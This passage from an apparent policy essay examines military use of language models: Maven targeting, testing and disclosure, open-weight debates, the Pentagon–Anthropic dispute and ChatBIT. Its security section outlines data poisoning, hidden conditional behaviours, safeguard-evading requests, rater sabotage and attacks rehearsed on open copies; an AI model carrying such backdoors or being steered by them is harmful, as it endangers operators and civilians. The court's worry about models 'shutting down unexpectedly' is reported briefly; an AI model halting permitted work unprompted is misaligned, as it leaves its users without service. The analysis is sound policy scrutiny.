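*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, as saying that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". It also reports that an Army unit using Maven needed only 20 people to match work that took 2,000 people in 2003. The reduction in staff is impressive, but it makes Cooper's assurance harder to assess, because a human decision is a weak safeguard if the person has little time to examine the evidence.

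Steven Feldstein, a former US official, makes this point in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). He says operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check that targets are legitimate, and that mistakes will follow. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, cares less about whether a person or a machine decides than about "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can repeat those errors faster.

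The attack on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab on the first day of the war illustrates the danger, though it is not clear that AI failed. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Klare reports more than 170 deaths. According to Klare, Central Command's preliminary assessment was that the site, formerly military, had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, and that Central Command's maps did not show it had become a school. Officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

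Nobody has shown that a language model contributed to the Minab strike. But the reported mistake resembles the gap in Scale's example, because choosing a better bomb cannot make an attack on a building lawful if the planner does not know what the building is for.

Evidence that AI has made targeting safer is also scarce. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early US military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Maven did not yet use language models at the time, so the study does not measure the newer systems' effects, but it is a reason to measure them.

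### Testing and disclosure

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon for this sort of information in a July 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. She asked whether the department uses AI at any stage of target selection, which tools it uses, and how it checks the accuracy of the targeting information they produce (Warren, 2026). She also asked what tests it runs to compare different companies' models on the same task. The department had cited as evidence of success that more than 1.3 million staff had written tens of millions of prompts in five months. Warren noted that these figures measure how much people use AI, not whether it gives them good answers.

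*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that the Pentagon has weakened its oversight of weapons testing. Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees testing of major weapons systems and ended its contractor support. Toh and Ayoub also doubt that human review will catch enough errors, because of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's output over their own judgement. The pressure and incomplete information of combat can make this bias worse.

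They describe the secrecy around military AI as a "triple black box" because the models are hard to interpret, the government classifies much of what it does with them, and companies keep technical details and contracts confidential. Defense Llama fits this description, since neither its test scores nor its users are public.

In February 2024, the Pentagon's AI office chose Scale to develop a way of testing language models for military use, nine months before the company launched its own military language model. Toh and Ayoub criticise the Pentagon for relying on a vendor, and compare the possible result to the self-regulation that aviation authorities allowed Boeing before two fatal crashes. Scale's experience with models may well make it good at designing tests, but the conflict of interest would matter less if people independent of the company ran the tests and the Pentagon published the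 results.

Toh and Ayoub accept that some details must stay secret, such as those that would expose intelligence sources. They propose that the military publish unclassified summaries of how it uses AI systems, whether it has tested them adequately and what contractors do. In a summary on Defense Llama, the military could state whether staff may use the model for weaponeering and whether munitions specialists have checked its answers, without identifying targets.

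## The dispute over open-weight models in military use

Scale could make Defense Llama because Meta publishes Llama's weights. Supporters of open-weight models say the models give armed forces more control over their software and more suppliers to choose from. Critics say that commercial models of any kind are too insecure to build military systems on, and that a company that publishes its weights also makes them available to its country's rivals.

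### The case for open weights

When Clegg announced Meta's exception, he predicted that the world would settle on an open standard for AI "whether the United States engages or not", as it had with the operating systems Linux and Android. He expected the standard to become part of other countries' infrastructure, manufacturing and finance, so he wanted it to be American rather than Chinese.

Open models have spread as Clegg expected, but American ones have not led. By July 2026 China dominated open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Clegg's argument is also a better reason for Meta to publish Llama than for the US military to use it, because a model on a classified network does little to set a standard elsewhere, except perhaps by reassuring other buyers.

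*Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, published by the think tank CSIS in August 2024, gave more practical reasons for open models. Training a large model is so expensive that a few companies could end up controlling the market, and open models let smaller firms sell military products without training their own. CSIS acknowledged that wealthy companies had developed many of the best open models. The gain in competition is therefore mostly among firms that adapt models.

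Those firms could also compete to maintain a model. A military model needs retuning as conditions change, and a contractor can't do that without the weights. CSIS compared weights to the technical data a mechanic needs to service a helicopter. The US Army values such data so highly that it turned down a bid $3.6 billion lower in an aircraft programme worth nearly $70 billion, because the bid did not fully meet its requirements for open designs.

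CSIS's other two reasons were that the military could run open models on its own secure machines, without having to vet the original developer, and that it could adapt them to specialised jobs that commercial developers neglect. CSIS called its evidence preliminary and asked the Pentagon to collect data on where it used open models and what they cost.

By 2026 supporters were putting more emphasis on the danger of depending on a vendor. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and decides who can use the model and how. Marks (2026), a retired general who once commanded the Army Intelligence Center, warned in *There's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems* that such companies can "restrict access overnight without warning". Marks argued that the military can maintain an open model whatever the developer's priorities. McSpadden, a retired Air Force intelligence officer,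 stressed that units could adapt open models for use without a network connection. He accepted that some missions, including strategic planning, would still need tightly controlled proprietary systems.

Neither officer's article discloses a tie to an AI company, though that does not rule one out. Other advocates have obvious commercial interests. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that "safety and security is frankly enhanced with open-source", according to TechSpot. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, makes the open Nemotron models and backs Reflection, a start-up working on open models. In July 2026, Huang also led an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose signatories include Meta, Scale and EdgeRunner. All three have sold or promoted military uses of open models. These advocates may still be right, but the military needs independent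 evidence on cost and security.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made vendor control a much more urgent issue. Anthropic's closed model, Claude, was already running on classified networks when the two sides failed to agree on limits to its use. Vincent reports that Anthropic wanted contract terms barring Claude's use for mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon rejected them and said defence software must be available for "all lawful purposes". In March 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut the company out of military contracts.

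Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations. Courts have split on the case. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the remaining designation and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

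Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, saying the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

The dispute supports only part of Marks's argument. It shows that a vendor may refuse terms the military wants. But Anthropic did not switch Claude off; the Pentagon decided to stop using it, and by 10 September had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. Using closed models from several suppliers would also have reduced that risk.

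Governments can interrupt access too. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that a government directive forced Anthropic to suspend two new models in June 2026. A copy of open weights on the military's own machines would keep working through either kind of interruption. But it would not change unless someone retuned or replaced it, and a two-year-old model is now far behind the best ones.

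On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. They were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, SpaceX, Oracle, Nvidia and Reflection. Nvidia's agreement centred on Nemotron, while Reflection had not yet released a model. Some of the contracts were unfinished, and the department did not say what it would pay or when the models would arrive, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

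Michael described open source as "a new effort here at the department". The remark is surprising because Scale had announced Defense Llama eighteen months earlier and said that combatant commands were using it. He may have meant direct agreements with the developers of open models, but the remark still suggests that Defense Llama had made little impression on the department's leadership.

### ChatBIT and the limits of a licence

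On 1 November 2024, three days before Meta announced its exception, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military tool on Llama without permission. The report, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), described a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The team fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters on 100,000 records of military dialogue to make ChatBIT. They intended it for similar uses to those Scale advertised for Defense Llama. They designed it to gather and process intelligence, and hoped to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

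Meta said that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". It had few ways to enforce that policy because the researchers already had the weights. A licence can deter a company that fears a lawsuit or wants to stay on good terms with Meta, but it is unlikely to deter a foreign army.

How much the researchers gained is unclear. They reported that ChatBIT beat some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone was using ChatBIT. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of words and word fragments used to train most models. That comparison is misleading because the researchers fine-tuned Llama, which had already learned from a vast amount of text. Fine-tuning needs far less data than training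 from scratch, as the SALUTE project showed.

Meta gave a better reply in a statement quoted in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024). The statement called one outdated version of Llama "irrelevant" when Chinese companies were releasing their own open models as fast as American companies, or faster. This argument was debatable in 2024 but is much more convincing now. However, it is in tension with Clegg's argument, because if Llama is a valuable foundation for America's allies, it was presumably of some value to the Chinese researchers who chose it.

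### The argument in Washington in 2026

Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to ChatBIT by calling for export controls on American AI. By July 2026 the debate among officials had largely shifted to whether to keep Chinese models out of the United States. On 16 July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights that scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

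The administration considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. Officials also discussed which models federal agencies should be allowed to use. They backed off after the technology industry protested, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Officials who feared stifling innovation had already blocked several similar proposals in 2025 (Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026)). In August the White House adopted a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. The framework states that it does not restrict open models after their release (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)).

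The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. OpenAI nevertheless signed Huang's letter and told the newspaper that both open and closed models had a role. Anthropic was the only leading American lab to decline. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company post that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that harmless ones were "a public good". He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. McSpadden suggests that Anthropic favours limits on open models to protect its own products, a motive Amodei denies.

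Amodei and the letter's signatories agree that a developer cannot control weights after publishing them. Amodei sees this as a danger because nobody can withdraw a model that turns out to help attackers. The signatories accept the risk but argue that defenders need comparable models and that more people can find and fix faults in open ones. Amodei thinks attackers may gain more, especially in biology, where a defence can take years to prepare. The developer's lack of control helps an army that holds the weights, but it also helps any enemy that holds them.

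Export controls could stop a company from publishing weights, but they would do little about weights already online. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that such controls can still work, but only if applied at the right points. Congress had not settled the matter by 2 December 2026, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

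### Personal data and routes of attack

Some objections would apply even if no rival ever downloaded Llama. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that the military should keep its AI systems separate from commercial models. Their first concern is the training data, which developers collect from the web and from data brokers, and which includes some personal information about civilians. The same information that helps advertisers reach people can help a military watch or target them. A model trained on it could therefore connect civilians' data to surveillance systems and target lists, including those of a hostile state.

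As a warning, they point to Lavender and two other Israeli systems that used personal data in Gaza, where they say error-prone predictions contributed to many civilian deaths. They acknowledge that none of the three is a general-purpose model like Llama. They also do not document a case in which personal data from a language model's weights put someone on a target list, so the danger they describe is more plausible than observed. An intelligence agency with its own databases may have little need for the patchy information a model retains from the web.

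Their security argument is stronger. An attacker can plant text on web pages that developers are likely to collect, hide a behaviour that appears only in certain conditions, or write a request that gets round a model's safeguards. People who rate a model's answers during training can also sabotage it by giving bad answers high scores. Military engineers normally guard against tampering by recording every component and where it came from, a practice called traceability. Commercial developers cannot supply such a record for the billions of web pages and the many workers behind a model. Scale has this problem with both the Llama training data it inherited from Meta and the examples it added from experts it has not named.

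Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that governments consider building military-only models, but admit that these would still make mistakes and could still leak training data. Such models would also be enormously expensive and might be much less capable than commercial ones.

Nearly all of this applies to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini as much as to Llama. Khlaaf and colleagues even doubt that keeping weights private protects national security, since attackers can extract training data or imitate a model by querying it. They have a point. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using answers from an Anthropic model to train its own, a technique called distillation. But imitation takes work and may be incomplete, and a company can try to detect it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, one of the studies they cite, describes extracting only part of a model,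 which is less useful than the complete file that Meta offers for download.

Open weights create an extra risk for a military user. An attacker can test attacks on a private copy of Llama 3 as often as necessary, then try the successful ones on a model derived from it. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research showing that attacks can transfer between models and warn that fine-tuning may not stop them. The attacker would still have to get the malicious text into Defense Llama on a secure network, perhaps by planting it in a public document that an analyst later uploads.

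### Why the definition of open source matters

The dispute over whether Llama is open source matters for security and export law. The Open Source Initiative, which coined the term and maintains its definition, published a definition for AI in 2024. According to Meyer, Llama does not meet it because Meta does not disclose the training data and restricts how the model is used. The Linux Foundation's definition also requires information about training data and permission for anyone to reuse and improve the model.

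The missing training data is a practical problem for the military. Anyone can examine Llama's weights, but no one can tell from those billions of numbers which documents the model learned from. Meta has not published enough for a Pentagon engineer to check Llama's sources for planted text, although Clegg praised "openness, transparency and accountability".

The restrictions on use are harder to judge. If Meta dropped them to meet the definition of open source, the Pentagon would no longer need an exception, but the Chinese army would also have permission. Meta would lose little real control, as ChatBIT shows, though it could no longer call such use unauthorised. Meyer points out that US export rules exempt open-source encryption software only if it is publicly available without restrictions on passing it on. If regulators treated AI the same way, Meta's conditions could prevent its models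 from being exempt.

### What open weights did for Defense Llama

Adaptation is the benefit that Defense Llama demonstrates best. Scale could change the model's weights to reduce refusals and teach it military language, which a customer with ordinary access to a closed model could not have done alone. Developers of closed models have since begun to offer something similar, and Vincent describes officials using "government-tuned" versions of leading commercial models. Access to the weights also does not guarantee success, as EdgeRunner's tuned version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed.

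If Tadross's account is right, open weights also helped Scale install the model on classified networks. They were not essential, since Palantir brought Claude, a closed-weight model, to such networks too. Scale has not said whether using Llama made security approval quicker or cheaper, as CSIS had expected it would.

The government gained another supplier because Scale could offer a language model without paying to train one from scratch. Scale has since also tuned Nvidia's Nemotron models, so it is not tied to Meta's technology. But Meta now owns nearly half of Scale, so the two companies are less independent than CSIS's description of a competitive market suggests.

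There is no sign that the government gained competing maintainers. A rival contractor could download Llama 3 but would have to repeat the tuning, because Scale keeps the tuned weights and training examples private. In CSIS's comparison, the Army would have the manual for the standard helicopter but not for the modifications it had paid for. Neither side has said that Scale's contracts give the government a copy of the tuned weights. If they don't, Scale could withdraw Defense Llama much as the vendor of a closed model could, and Marks's argument would apply only to the military's access to ordinary Llama.

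Foreign rivals appear to have gained nothing new from Defense Llama. Llama 3 had already been public for months, and Scale kept its own additions private. The Chinese team had described ChatBIT in June 2024, so it did not need to get the idea from Scale. ChatBIT is an argument against releasing Llama's weights, which Meta would probably have published even if the US military had not wanted to use them.

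Scale keeps the tuned weights secret, which denies them to other American contractors as well as to rivals. The Pentagon could avoid this trade-off by requiring a vendor to give the tuned weights and training data to the government alone. A second company with the necessary clearance could then test, repair or replace the model without anything becoming public.
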